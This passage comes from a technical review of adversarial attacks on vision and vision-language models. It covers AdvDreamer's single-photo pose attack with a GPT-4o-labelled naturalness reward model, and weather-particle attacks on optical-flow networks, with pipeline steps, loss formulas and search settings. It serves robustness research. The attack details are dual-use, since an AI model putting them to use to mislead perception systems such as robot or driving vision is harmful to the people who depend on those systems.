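In the extended version, Ruan and colleagues also tested vision-language models. The largest BLIP-2 scored 57.9% on ImageNet-V+, and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 48.5%. They measure the drop from ImageNet photographs, which is 19 points for BLIP-2. IM3D's general views are a better baseline because they show the same objects as ImageNet-V+. BLIP-2 does better on those views than on ImageNet, so its drop from that baseline is larger, at 26 points.

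These models date from 2023 or earlier, and later ones improved. *Omniview-Tuning* (2024) trained small modules added to three OpenCLIP models on varied viewpoints, which raised their ImageNet-V+ accuracy by 17 to 22 points, to between 60 and 70%, without reducing their ImageNet accuracy. In Ollikka's comparison, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 were still brittle on unusual poses while Gemini 1.5 was very robust, though no attack had selected those poses. Both results are now two years old, and neither they nor the earlier scores are a guide to how current systems handle unusual angles.

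The closest tests from 2025 and 2026 concern robots. Vision-language-action models take camera pictures and a written instruction, and output movements. *Eva-VLA* (2025) optimises physical variations in simulated tasks to make such models fail, which resembles ViewFool's search. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites an evaluation, LIBERO-Plus, in which changes to the camera reduced success rates from over 90% to below 30%. LIBERO-Plus did not include a search for the worst camera position, so such a search might reduce success rates further. A model can also fail a task without misidentifying the object. It may recognise a cup but reach for the wrong place because it learned its movements from one fixed camera.

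## Moving an object in a photograph under a learned naturalness score

ViewFool needs 100 pictures of an object to show it from a new angle. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs only one. AdvDreamer cuts the main object out of a photograph, rebuilds it in three dimensions, turns, shifts or resizes it, and blends it back into the scene. Because a single photograph shows only one side of the object, generative models must invent the rest, and the attack's search can exploit their mistakes. To counter this, the team trained a separate network to score how natural each picture looks. Ruan and colleagues posted the preprint in December 2024 and presented the work at ICCV in October 2025.

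### From one photograph to a moved object

Six numbers describe the movement: three angles, two shifts and a scale. According to the *Advdreamer Unveils* (2025) supplement, the object can rotate fully about one axis, but only 20° either way about the second and 10° about the third. It can shift by up to 100 units in each direction and be scaled to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original size. These ranges are meant to keep the object recognisable, but it can still end up off the ground.

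1. Grounded-SAM, a segmentation tool, cuts out the main object, and a diffusion model fills the hole in the background.
2. TripoSR, a network that builds a 3D model from one picture, reconstructs the object and renders it in a new pose.
3. AnyDoor, a diffusion model that inserts objects into scenes, blends the object into the background and handles shadows and overlaps.
4. The attack scores each picture in the batch, and CMA-ES uses the scores to update a Gaussian distribution over the six numbers. The search then returns to step 2, for 15 rounds in all.

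Each tool can introduce different flaws. The segmentation may cut off a thin handle, and the repaired background may keep traces of the object. TripoSR estimates the back of a van from its front, so a half turn shows a surface that was not visible in the photograph. AnyDoor may blur details or leave the object without support. GPT-4o's comments on three sample pictures mention a pillow that seems to float above a bed, a police car with too little detail, and an unsupported object with poorly defined edges.

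Ruan and colleagues found that searching only for high loss often produces distorted shapes and impossible scenes. They say this happens because the generative models handle some inputs poorly, and because a low-quality picture tends to be far from its correct label in meaning, so a badly distorted van counts as a successful attack.

They expect learning a distribution of poses instead of a single pose to give some protection, because random changes in appearance are unlikely to mislead the model every time. This should help with errors from AnyDoor, whose output varies from run to run, but much less with those from TripoSR, whose inaccurate reconstruction of the object's back reappears whenever the back is in view.

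### A network that scores naturalness

To train the naturalness reward model, the team moved objects at random in ImageNet photographs and generated pictures. GPT-4o then scored each result from 0 to 4 for visual realism (blur, odd colours and signs of image generation) and for physical plausibility (support, light and shadows). The team checked the scores by hand and corrected obvious errors. The number of training pictures is given as 120,000 in the revised preprint and 100,000 in the supplement.

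The reward model passes a picture through DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabeled pictures. DINOv2 produces a vector for each small patch, and the reward model averages these vectors into one vector of 1,024 numbers. From this vector, two small networks called heads each predict one of the five possible scores, one for realism and the other for plausibility. The naturalness score is the average of the two.

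Averaging over patches makes some faults harder to detect. Whether a wheel touches the road, for example, depends on where each is, and the average discards much of that information. Some of it remains because DINOv2's patch vectors also carry some context from the rest of the picture.

The reward model was trained on pictures made with random movements, while the search selects movements that cause a high loss. The search may therefore produce kinds of damage that were rare in training, where the reward model is less reliable. It can exploit any fault that the reward model fails to penalise.

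### Ten strongest, then five most natural

The attack term is −log p_t, as in Liu and colleagues' lighting attack. For classification, it covers the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so calling a crate a carton is as much an error as calling it a train.

AdvDreamer combines attack loss with naturalness by ranking candidates on each in turn. In each round it keeps the ten candidates with the highest attack loss, then the five most natural of those ten, and moves the Gaussian towards these five. The order by attack loss doesn't matter within the ten, so even the strongest attack is dropped if it ranks seventh for naturalness.

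A very strong attack therefore can't make up for a low naturalness score, as it can with a weighted penalty. The rule also needs no weight to balance the loss against the score. But it only compares candidates with each other, so the five most natural of the ten guide the search even if all ten look terrible, and the other five are dropped even if all ten look fine.

The printed formula for the naturalness loss conflicts with this rule:

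$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Nat}}(X') = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Score}_R(X') + \text{Score}_P(X')\big)$$

L_Nat is −4 for a perfect picture and 0 for the worst possible one. Ruan and colleagues describe keeping the candidates with the highest L_Nat, which are the least natural. Their complete objective maximises the sum of the attack term and L_Nat, so it also rewards unnatural pictures. The program must have selected pictures with low L_Nat instead, because pictures made with the reward model scored about a point higher than those made without it.

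The published running times raise another doubt. Each candidate takes about 6.6 seconds to render and blend, and a full run of 15 rounds takes about 16.5 minutes, which leaves time for only ten candidates per round. If the batch contains ten candidates, the ten strongest are the whole batch, and attack strength has no influence on which five survive. We would then have no reason to expect the search to beat random movement, but it did beat it.

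The batches may have been larger than the timings suggest, or the program may have followed the supplement's pseudocode, which sorts candidates by a weighted sum. With a weighted sum, the scale of the two terms matters again. In the earlier lighting example, fooling the model raised the attack term by 0.10 without CLIP's temperature. At a weight of 1, a 0.10 drop in naturalness would cancel that gain. Anyone repeating the attack would need to know the batch size, the rule the program used and, for a weighted sum, the weight and the temperature.

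### What naturalness cost

Ruan and colleagues ran the search against OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with and without the reward model. The accuracies are averages over pictures drawn from the learned distribution, and the naturalness scores run from 0 to 4.

| Version | Accuracy | Visual realism | Physical plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 62.6% | – | – |
| Search without the reward model | 48.6% | 1.60 | 1.39 |
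| Search with the reward model | 54.0% | 2.52 | 2.57 |

The reward model raised realism by 0.92 points and plausibility by 1.18, but it reduced what the search added to the error rate by 39%. Random movement alone produced an error rate of 37.4%. The search raised this to 51.4% without the reward model and to 46.0% with it, so its gain fell from 14.0 percentage points to 8.6. Ruan and colleagues call the loss of attack strength "marginal", and it is fairly small relative to the total error rate, which fell by about a tenth.

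Finding fewer errors isn't necessarily worse for someone testing a model. Some of the missing errors must have come from pictures in which the object was distorted or hardly visible, and discarding those makes the test more accurate. Others may have come from valid but unusual poses that the reward model wrongly scored as implausible. People could count how many of the pictures that only the unrestricted search found still show a recognisable object.

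A fair comparison would also apply the same filter to the random baseline. Random movements went through the same tools with no check on naturalness, so some of the baseline's errors must come from damaged pictures too. If the team had kept only random pictures with scores near 2.5, the baseline accuracy might have been higher than 62.6%, and the search's remaining contribution larger than 8.6 points.

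### GPT-4o's scores and human ratings

The ablation is partly circular, because GPT-4o judged the effect of a reward model trained on GPT-4o's own labels. Suppose GPT-4o gives low plausibility scores to any car seen from behind. The reward model would learn to do the same, the search would avoid such views, and GPT-4o's scores would rise even though people would see no improvement. *Preference Leakage* (2025) documents a similar bias in tests of language models, where a judge favours models trained on its own output or that of a closely related model.

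If the search had found pictures that the reward model wrongly rated as natural, GPT-4o would probably have given them low scores. Its scores instead rose by about a point, which suggests that the reward model's scores stayed in line with GPT-4o's during the search. The test doesn't show how well GPT-4o's scores match human judgement.

Volunteers rated 175 test pictures. According to the supplement, the reward model's score fell within one point of theirs for 67.82% of the pictures, and GPT-4o's for 64.94%. Two raters choosing scores from 0 to 4 at random would agree this closely 52% of the time. A rater who always answered 2 would be within a point of a random rater 60% of the time, and would match human ratings more often than that if they cluster in the middle. The agreement is therefore modest. The reward model's lead over GPT-4o amounts to about five pictures, which is too few to show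 that it is better.

The reward model matched its GPT-4o-based labels exactly 75.03% of the time on held-out pictures. It came within one point of people's scores less often, although that is a much easier test, so it learned GPT-4o's corrected scores better than human judgement. Disagreement among people may explain part of the gap, but Ruan and colleagues do not report how often two volunteers agreed.

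A second comparison in the supplement scores the pictures with the reward model itself. The table shows those scores and how many pictures from each source misled two models. OOD-CV, like ObjectNet, consists of real photographs of objects in unusual poses or from unusual viewpoints.

| Source | Misled OpenCLIP | Misled GPT-4o | Realism | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-CV photographs | 17.3% | 2.0% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
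| ObjectNet photographs | 23.8% | 0.0% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| ViewFool | 45.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| GMVFool | 61.9% | 7.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| AdvDreamer | 82.0% | 38.4% | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Real photographs scored only 3.0 to 3.3 out of a maximum of 4, so AdvDreamer's pictures are closer to them than a comparison with the maximum suggests. However, AdvDreamer selected its pictures using the same reward model that scored them here, while ViewFool and GMVFool did not. Those two attacks also render isolated objects, and their scores may be lower because there is no ground beneath the objects.

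The GPT-4o column is harder to explain by pose alone. ViewFool and GMVFool searched specifically for misleading angles, yet their pictures misled GPT-4o less than 8% of the time. AdvDreamer's pictures misled it five times as often as GMVFool's. The busier backgrounds in AdvDreamer's pictures may make the objects harder to find, but invented surfaces and blending faults may also have removed details that GPT-4o needed.

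### Photographs and generated scenes

An identity control for AdvDreamer would cut out the object, rebuild it and put it back in its original pose. Ruan and colleagues report no such control, but they also ran the attack on scenes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and this test is a partial substitute. The object and background in these scenes are separate pictures from the start, so there is nothing to cut out or repair. The figures are accuracies for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.

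| Pictures | Photographs | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Random movement | 62.6% | 89.9% |
| Samples from the learned distribution | 54.0% | 86.0% |
| Centre of the distribution | 18.0% | 62.3% |

Random movement lowered accuracy by 35 points on photographs but by only 8 on generated scenes. If turning and shifting an object were the main cause of the errors, the two drops should be closer. The larger drop on photographs may come from cutting the object out and repairing the background, or from TripoSR having more trouble with real objects. Generated objects may also be more typical of their class, and so easier to recognise from any side. Only an identity control on both sets could separate these causes.

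Model size made almost no difference. The largest OpenCLIP model has 2.5 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the smallest, but scored 63.5% under random movement and 18.7% at the centre of the distribution. Liu and colleagues had suggested that larger encoders may resist changes in light better, but no such pattern appears here. This would be expected if many of the pictures had lost details that any model would need.

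### The centre and its surroundings

Accuracy on photographs was 54.0% for samples from the learned distribution and 18.0% at its centre, a gap of 36 points. In ViewFool's tests, the corresponding gap in success rate was about 9 points at the usual entropy weight. The weak spots AdvDreamer finds therefore seem to be much narrower, so a pose slightly off the centre often no longer misleads the model.

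The settings allow a rough estimate of the samples' spread. The search starts with a step size of 0.5 and repeatedly multiplies it by 0.9. If it does so after each of the 15 rounds, the final step size is about 0.10. Unless CMA-ES has reshaped the distribution, this gives a spread of roughly 18° around the main axis near the middle of the range, 2° and 1° around the other two axes, and 10 units in each shift. Because the decay narrows the distribution on a schedule, its width is a poor measure of the width of the weak region. AdvDreamer also does not reward spread, so it has no diversity constraint.

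Ruan and colleagues tested the surroundings more directly on five photographs. They widened the learned distribution by different amounts and drew 100 pictures each time. The success rate fell as the distribution widened, which they take to confirm that the search found the most vulnerable regions. The result shows that the centre is more vulnerable than its neighbourhood, but an even more vulnerable spot could exist elsewhere.

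The team made ten random pictures for each photograph but reported only their average accuracy. The 18.0% figure should also be compared with accuracy on the worst of the ten, which would show how much of the drop requires a search.

### Transfer to other models

Poses that the search found against OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 also misled other models.

| Tested model | Unaltered | Samples | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
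| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (attacked directly) | 97.7% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.3% | 48.7% | 29.7% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 49.3% | 30.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 95.3% | 55.3% | 34.0% |
| BLIP ViT-B/16 | 82.7% | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% |

A direct attack is still stronger at the centre, where BLIP's accuracy fell to 17.3% when the search targeted BLIP itself and to 30.7% when it targeted OpenCLIP. For samples the order reverses, with BLIP's accuracy at 51.3% under its own attack and 48.4% under OpenCLIP's. The damage away from the centre therefore depends little on which model the search targeted. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to training collections that contain too few views of each object, but faults in the rendered pictures would produce the same pattern, since every model receives the same damaged object.

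The team also tested larger models on captions and questions, using poses found by attacking the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. GPT-4o answered 75.4% of the questions correctly on unaltered photographs, 50.7% on samples and 50.3% at the centre. GPT-4o-mini lost about as many points as GPT-4o. A version of GPT-4 scored GPT-4o's captions by comparing them with human ones, and on COCO the score dropped from 25.0 to 16.1 out of 30 at the centre.

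GPT-4o lost 25 points, which is large for a model that the search never used, but the samples and the centre lowered its score almost equally. If one specific pose had caused the loss, the centre should have lowered the score clearly more than the samples did, as it did for the classifiers. The cause is more likely something all the pictures share, such as the rendering or, as in the lighting tests, the answer key. Moving a cup or repairing the background can change the right answer, but the judge saw only text and used answers written for the original photograph. The results for captions and questions also lack a random baseline, so they do not show how much of GPT-4o's loss came from the search.

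### Copying the poses by hand

The physical test uses video of real objects instead of images made with TripoSR and AnyDoor. The team photographed 12 objects from traffic and household settings in ordinary positions, ran AdvDreamer against OpenCLIP, and then filmed the real objects in the resulting poses. The videos contain 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP had to name the object, while LLaVA-1.5 answered a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question about it.

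| Pictures | OpenCLIP | LLaVA, multiple choice | LLaVA, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |
| AdvDreamer's pictures | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Filmed copies of the poses | 51.3% | 33.6% | 45.1% |

About half of OpenCLIP's errors disappeared when a camera replaced the generative tools. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to differences between generated and real pictures and to camera movement, and both probably matter. A person cannot copy a pose exactly, and the weak spots seem to be narrow, so some filmed poses may have missed them. Other errors must have depended on faults in the generated pictures that the real object doesn't have.

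The average hides large differences between the objects, and the frames of one video are too alike to count as separate tests.

| Object | OpenCLIP's accuracy on the filmed copy |
|---|---|
| Water jug | 0.0% |
| Trash bin | 0.4% |
| Fire truck | 1.0% |
| Police van | 25.3% |
| Traffic light | 47.2% |
| Street sign | 48.2% |
| Airliner | 49.4% |
| Ambulance | 68.4% |
| Forklift | 85.0% |
| Tank | 90.9% |
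| Laptop | 99.5% |
| Shoe | 100.0% |

OpenCLIP misidentified the water jug, the trash bin and the fire truck in nearly every frame, although it had recognised all three in ordinary positions. The real view was therefore enough to cause these errors, through either the pose or something else that changed during filming. OpenCLIP recognised the shoe and the laptop almost every time, so their digital pictures either contained a fault or showed a pose that the team did not quite reproduce. Rendering each object in its exact pose from the video would help to distinguish these two explanations.

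Independent evidence shows that an unusual pose can mislead a model while the object remains clear to people, so pose alone could plausibly cause such errors. In Ollikka's comparison, people with unlimited time recognised 98.9% of objects in unusual poses. For some objects that all the purely visual networks got wrong, most viewers chose the right answer even when they saw the picture for only 40 milliseconds.

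The physical test lacks a random baseline because nobody filmed the 12 objects in arbitrary poses. Random movement alone produced an error rate of 37.4% in the digital test, so the filmed error rate of 48.7% may be only slightly above what random poses would have produced. The two models also failed on different objects. OpenCLIP named the tank in 90.9% of frames, while LLaVA chose the right option for it in only 5.3%, so a pose that misleads one model may not mislead another.

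### A benchmark of the hardest pictures

MM3DTBench collects 215 of the most difficult pictures, some from AdvDreamer and some from the physical copies. Each comes with a question, such as "What is the object on the right side of the table?", which the model answers once by choosing from four options and once in its own words. Ruan and colleagues tested 13 models, and GPT-4o came first with 69.3% on the multiple-choice version and 47.4% on the free answers. Claude 3 scored 35.8% and 24.2%. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice version.

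The published scores combine generated and filmed pictures, so a low score could mean that a model is weak on unusual poses or that it struggles with badly rendered objects. The benchmark would be more informative if it also gave separate scores for the filmed pictures and for the same objects before anyone moved them. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their results do not show how current systems would perform.

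## Adding snow and rain that move correctly between video frames

AdvDreamer has to redraw a photograph before it can move an object, and faults in the redrawing can themselves cause errors. An attack that adds snow needs to draw only the flakes, but in a video they must also move believably between frames. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) describes an attack that places snow, rain, sparks or fog in the 3D scene and adjusts the particles until a network misjudges the motion between two frames.

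### Why separate frames are not enough

Optical flow assigns each pixel of a frame an arrow that points to where the same part of the scene appears in the next frame. If the corner of a wall moves from pixel (100, 50) to (104, 50), its arrow is (4, 0). *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) defines optical flow as the true 3D motion of visible surfaces, projected onto the image. Robots use optical flow to navigate, and video software uses it for editing.

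If an attacker draws snow on each frame separately, a flake in the first frame has no counterpart in the second, so a flow network must match it to another flake or to the background. Its errors would show only that it cannot match unrelated dots, which it never has to do in real snowfall. Consistent weather has to follow the scene's geometry. A flake near the camera should move farther across the picture between frames than a distant one, and it should disappear when it passes behind a wall. A fog cloud between two houses should stay there when the camera turns.

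Earlier weather attacks targeted single-image tasks such as classification and object detection. According to Schmalfuss and colleagues' survey, none of them kept the weather consistent over time, and only one, a haze attack, accounted for the scene's geometry.

### From a point in space to a flake in two frames

The renderer needs a depth map, which gives the distance to the scene at every pixel, and the camera's position in both frames.

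1. Scatter particles at random through the part of the scene that is visible in either frame, and give each one a 3D position p₁ and a motion m.
2. Give each particle a small grey-scale picture of a flake, turned by a random angle. Shrink it with distance, set its opacity and blur it as an out-of-focus lens would.
3. For rain and sparks, replace each particle with 10 or 20 fainter copies along its path, so that the streak follows both the fall and the movement of the camera.
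4. Project each particle into both frames.
5. Hide the parts that lie behind nearer objects.
6. Blend what remains into the picture.

The projection in step 4 is

$$p_1^I = P(p_1 + \delta_1), \qquad p_2^I = P\big(T(p_1 + \delta_1) + m + \delta_2\big)$$

P is the camera's projection, and T converts positions from the first camera's coordinates to the second's. The offsets δ₁ and δ₂ are zero for random weather, and the attack changes them later. With a hypothetical focal length of 1,000 pixels, a flake that falls 0.2 units moves 100 pixels at a depth of 2 but 10 pixels at a depth of 20. As printed, the formula adds the fall after converting to the second camera's coordinates, so the flake moves along that camera's vertical axis. Unless the program rotates m first, snow falls straight down only when the camera is level.

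Step 5 multiplies the flake by a visibility value that depends on its depth d and the scene's depth D at that pixel:

$$V = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(d-D)}}$$

Schmalfuss and colleagues use β = 250 for ordinary rendering and β = 30 when they need gradients. A flake 0.02 units behind a wall is 0.7% visible with the first setting and 35% visible with the second. The softer setting is useful because a fully hidden flake has almost no gradient, so the search would barely move it forward even when that might help. If the attacked pictures also use the softer setting, flakes can show faintly through the surfaces in front of them.

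In step 6, snow, rain and sparks simply add their brightness to the picture. Fog uses alpha blending, in which a particle covers part of the background:

$$I' = I\Big(1-\sum_j \theta_j B_j\Big) + \sum_j \gamma_j\theta_j B_j$$

Here θ is the particle's opacity, B its template and γ its colour. This version avoids sorting the particles by depth, but it fails when opaque particles overlap. Two overlapping grey particles, each with a colour of 0.5 and an opacity of 0.75, in front of a white sky give 1 × (1 − 1.5) + 0.75 = 0.25, which is darker than both the particles and the sky.

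With no particles, both blending formulas return the original picture exactly, so an identity control would show no damage. This is a clear advantage over the diffusion models in the lighting and pose attacks.

The projection, visibility and blending steps are differentiable. A flake usually lands between pixels, so the renderer divides its brightness among the nearest ones. A tiny shift in the flake's position therefore changes the picture smoothly. The random choices in steps 1 and 2 happen once, before the search.

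### What the attack can change

The attack adjusts each particle's starting position (δ₁), motion (δ₂), colour and opacity. For fog, it leaves δ₂ at zero, so the clouds stay still in the scene. A tanh conversion, like the one in the lighting attack, keeps colour and opacity within their valid ranges.

The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{AEE}(\check f, f^T) + \sum_{t=1,2}\frac{\alpha_t}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{P}}\frac{\lVert\delta_t^{\,j}\rVert^2}{d_t^{\,j}}$$

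The average endpoint error (AEE) is the average length of the difference between two sets of flow vectors. The first term measures how far the predicted flow f̌ is from a target f^T that is zero everywhere, representing a scene with no motion. The search minimises the loss, and both penalties have the correct sign for this.

The penalty on δ₁ keeps flakes near their random starting points. Without it, the search could hide a moving character by gathering flakes in front of it. The penalty on δ₂ keeps the flakes falling naturally, since flakes that hung in the air or moved with the camera would directly create an impression of stillness.

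Dividing the penalty by depth lets distant particles move farther, to compensate for their shifts looking smaller on screen. Schmalfuss and colleagues want similar on-screen shifts at every depth, but the formula only partly achieves this. At four times the depth, a particle can move twice as far for the same penalty, which is only half as far on screen. Dividing by the square of the depth would make the on-screen shifts equal.

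The penalty also averages over all particles, so a single strange one barely raises it. With both weights at 1,000, a flake at a depth of 10 needs an offset of 0.2 to stop falling. If all 3,000 flakes stopped falling, they would add 4 pixels to the loss, but one alone adds only 0.0013.

No term compares particles with each other, so nothing directly prevents clusters. The flakes start spread out and move little, so a large cluster is unlikely, although close neighbours can still merge. Different random starting positions should also lead to different snowfalls, so the attack can produce varied results without an entropic regulariser, but the search does nothing to increase this variety.

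### A short search may matter more than the penalty

Schmalfuss and colleagues set both penalty weights to 1,000 in every experiment, so they did not measure what the penalties preserve or worsen. Their other settings suggest that the penalties had little effect.

The search takes 750 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001. Adam normally changes a value by at most about the learning rate in each step, so a coordinate can move roughly 0.0075 units in total. With the invented focal length from before, that shifts a flake at a depth of 2 by about 4 pixels. Even if every flake at that depth moved that far in all three directions, each penalty would add only 0.08 pixels to the loss, while the search changes the flow by several pixels. The number and size of the steps therefore probably keep the flakes in place, and the penalties would matter more in a longer search.

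This also fits Schmalfuss and colleagues' observation that random and searched particles hardly differ in position. They conclude that people cannot tell the two apart, but they base this on example pictures, not tests with viewers. Even if searched snow looks like random rendered snow, it may still look unlike real snow, because the renderer leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. For example, snow can fall in a sunlit scene with sharp shadows and dry ground.

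### Random snow and searched snow

The main tests use Sintel, a set of animated film frames with depth and camera data. Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked six flow networks and measured the average distance, in pixels, between each network's flow on the original frames and its flow on the snowy ones. A larger distance means the snow changed the prediction more. The last column shows results for PCFA, an older attack that adds limited noise to the pixels.

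| Network | 3,000 random flakes | 3,000 searched flakes | Added by search | 5,000 random flakes | PCFA noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 4.88 | 23.42 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 5.99 | 14.62 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 3.19 | 8.67 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 5.29 | 9.81 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 5.71 | 7.91 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 3.83 | 5.53 | 14.68 |

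Random snow accounts for 63 to 71% of the total change in the first three networks and 42 to 49% in the other three, which are more accurate. The random baseline uses only one snowfall per pair of frames, so the worst of many random snowfalls might account for a larger share of the change.

Schmalfuss and colleagues stress that networks that resist pixel noise well, such as FlowNet2 and SpyNet, are especially vulnerable to adversarial weather. In the table, this holds for the total change, but most of the difference comes from ordinary snow. The search added more change for RAFT and GMA than for FlowNet2, and the least for SpyNet.

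The amount of snow matters as much as its arrangement. Raising the number of random flakes from 3,000 to 5,000 harmed FlowNet2 more than the search did, and harmed RAFT nearly as much. A limit on density is therefore an important constraint in this attack, although it is not part of the loss.

Falling snow really moves, so even a perfect network would correctly report a change in flow and score above zero. Oei and colleagues tested how much this matters for random rain, using an extended version of the renderer. When they left out the pixels that the rain had altered, about 90% of the picture, the scores changed by at most 5%. Most of the score must therefore come from disturbed flow in the background. Schmalfuss and colleagues had suggested the same from their example pictures. In these, less accurate networks spread the motion of single flakes over large areas, while RAFT and FlowFormer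 showed many flakes as separate dots.

### Rain, sparks and fog

For the other kinds of weather, Schmalfuss and colleagues ran the search on only 115 pairs of frames. The rain and sparks that the search found changed RAFT's flow by 9.5 and 8.7 pixels, compared with 11.2 for snow. The fog it found changed the flow by only 0.9 pixels, much less than the 3.6 for random fog on the full dataset.

If the search barely moved the clouds, it cannot have made fog that much less harmful. The choice of frames may explain the gap, but RAFT's results for searched snow were similar on both sets of frames. Without a random fog result on the same 115 pairs, there is no evidence that searched fog is more harmful than random fog.

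### Which properties the search needs

Another experiment on the 115 pairs started with grey particles and let the attack change different properties.

| Properties the attack could change | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random particles) | 4.42 | 3.80 | 3.77 | 2.56 |
| Starting position | 7.08 | 7.39 | 8.64 | 5.33 |
| Motion | 5.64 | 5.83 | 6.69 | 4.04 |
| Starting position and motion | 7.71 | 8.27 | 9.42 | 5.49 |
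| Colour and opacity | 8.94 | 7.39 | 8.99 | 5.84 |
| All four | 7.78 | 8.32 | 9.50 | 5.71 |

Changing only the particles' starting positions produced 80 to 96% of the gain from changing position and motion together, across all six networks. An attacker could therefore fix every particle's 3D motion, which would rule out hovering or drifting flakes, and lose at most a fifth of that gain. The study doesn't directly measure how much a consistency constraint weakens the attack, but this comparison is its closest estimate.

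Oddly, the last row shows that the attack on SpyNet and FlowFormer became weaker when it could also change the positions. Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that these networks are more sensitive to colour and opacity than to motion. But the search used a learning rate of 0.001 for colour and opacity alone, and 0.00001 for all four properties. At the smaller rate, 750 steps can change a colour by only about one level out of 255. In practice, the last row tests positions and motion again, which is why it never exceeds the row for those two by more than 0.22 pixels. The main snow attack also used the smaller rate, so its flakes kept nearly their original colour. A larger rate for colour might strengthen the attack, but it could also produce grey flakes among the white ones, which the loss does not penalise.

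The small shifts in position also seem to work mainly against the network they were made for. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2022) tested an earlier version of the attack in *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow*. They measured how far the predicted flow was from the zero target, so a lower number meant a stronger attack. FlowNet2 scored 21.9 under random snow and 3.2 under snow made for it, but 14.2 under snow made for GMA and 16.5 under snow made for SpyNet. For SpyNet, snow made for the other two networks was no stronger than random snow. Much of the added harm therefore depends on details of each network, and misleading another network as badly would require different snow.

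### Training on ordinary snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained RAFT on the "final" version of Sintel with random snow added to none, half or all of the frames. The last column shows how far RAFT's flow is from the correct flow on that version's test frames, without added weather. The other columns show the change in flow, as before.

| Snowy training frames | Random snow | Searched snow | Random rain | Searched rain | Random fog | Error without weather |
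|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.19 | 9.93 | 3.60 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 3.17 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 3.76 | 1.66 | 5.96 | 3.52 | 3.16 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 3.48 | 1.37 | 5.61 | 3.57 | 3.38 |

Training RAFT with snow in 50% of the frames reduced the effect of random snow by 78% and of searched snow by 62%. It also helped against rain and sparks, which are made of similar small particles, but not against fog. The tests used a different random seed, so RAFT could not have memorised the snow's positions, but they used the same renderer and no real snow.

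The 50% version was also slightly more accurate on frames without weather, by 0.012 pixels, but the 100% version was less accurate on them. Random snow is much faster to produce than searched snow, which can take several days for the Sintel test set. Schmalfuss and colleagues did not train on searched snow, so its benefit is unknown. For camera positions, searched training pictures had been much more useful than random ones.

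### Later work on consistent weather

The 2023 renderer covers only two steps in time. Oei and colleagues extended it to longer particle paths and to stereo cameras, where the same drop must appear at the right place in the left and right pictures. They also let the light of the scene affect the colour of the particles. For fog they replaced the separate clouds with a standard formula that fades each point according to its depth D:

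$$I' = I\,e^{-D\ln 20/d_m} + l\,\big(1-e^{-D\ln 20/d_m}\big)$$

The visibility range d_m is 45, and l is the brightness of the sky. The fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A point at a depth of 15 keeps 37% of its original brightness, while one at 45 keeps 5%, and the fog's light replaces the rest.

Oei and colleagues used random weather rather than an attack, but rain still changed RAFT's flow by 42 pixels on average. A brightness change with a similar effect on SSIM changed it by 0.9 pixels. The same rain changed the flow from GMFlow, a newer network, by only 8.6 pixels.

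A recent weather attack on vision-language models lacks this consistency. In *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add rain to single photographs without a depth map. They first mix a fixed layer of rain into the picture, at a strength between 2 and 70%. They then use CMA-ES to adjust the density, length, direction and blur of the streaks, together with a map of Gaussian lights like the one Liu and colleagues used. Penalties limit the change in network features, SSIM, and overall and peak brightness.

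On Liu and colleagues' 300 photographs, the rain lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 97% to 35%, while searched lamps lowered it to 46%. Without the multi-scale raindrops, accuracy fell by only 12 points instead of 62. Hu and colleagues report that changing the penalty weights hardly affected success, but they give no naturalness scores, so the penalties may have been too weak to have an effect. They also report no results for random rain. The photographs include beds and toilets, and rain indoors is implausible however realistic each streak looks.

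Newer weather generators could make a future attack's scenes more realistic. *IntrinsicWeather* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates a photograph into materials, geometry and light before redrawing it, so that rain can also wet the road and change the shadows. For video, *Semantic-Aware, Physics-Informed, Geometry-Grounded Weather Video Synthesis* (2026) simulates particles under gravity, wind and turbulence and aligns them with the scene, and *AutoAWG* (2026) aims to keep weather consistent across several car cameras. *RealWeather* (2026) includes a five-point scale for foggy driving videos that an attack could also use. Fog that hides distant buildings but leaves the nearby road visible can earn full marks, while a uniform layer gets at most three. All four produce or edit weather but do not search for harmful settings. An attack built on one of the generative models would again need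 an identity control.

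## Attacks that must work in a simulated home or a real scene

The snow attack can choose the position of every flake, which nobody could do outdoors. Other attacks use only changes that a person could make with a light switch, a torch or a sheet of stickers. This limit makes an attack physically feasible but not necessarily natural. For example, a person could switch a ceiling lamp on and off forty times in a minute, but everyone in the room would notice. A relit photograph, by contrast, can look ordinary even when no lamp in the room could produce its lighting.

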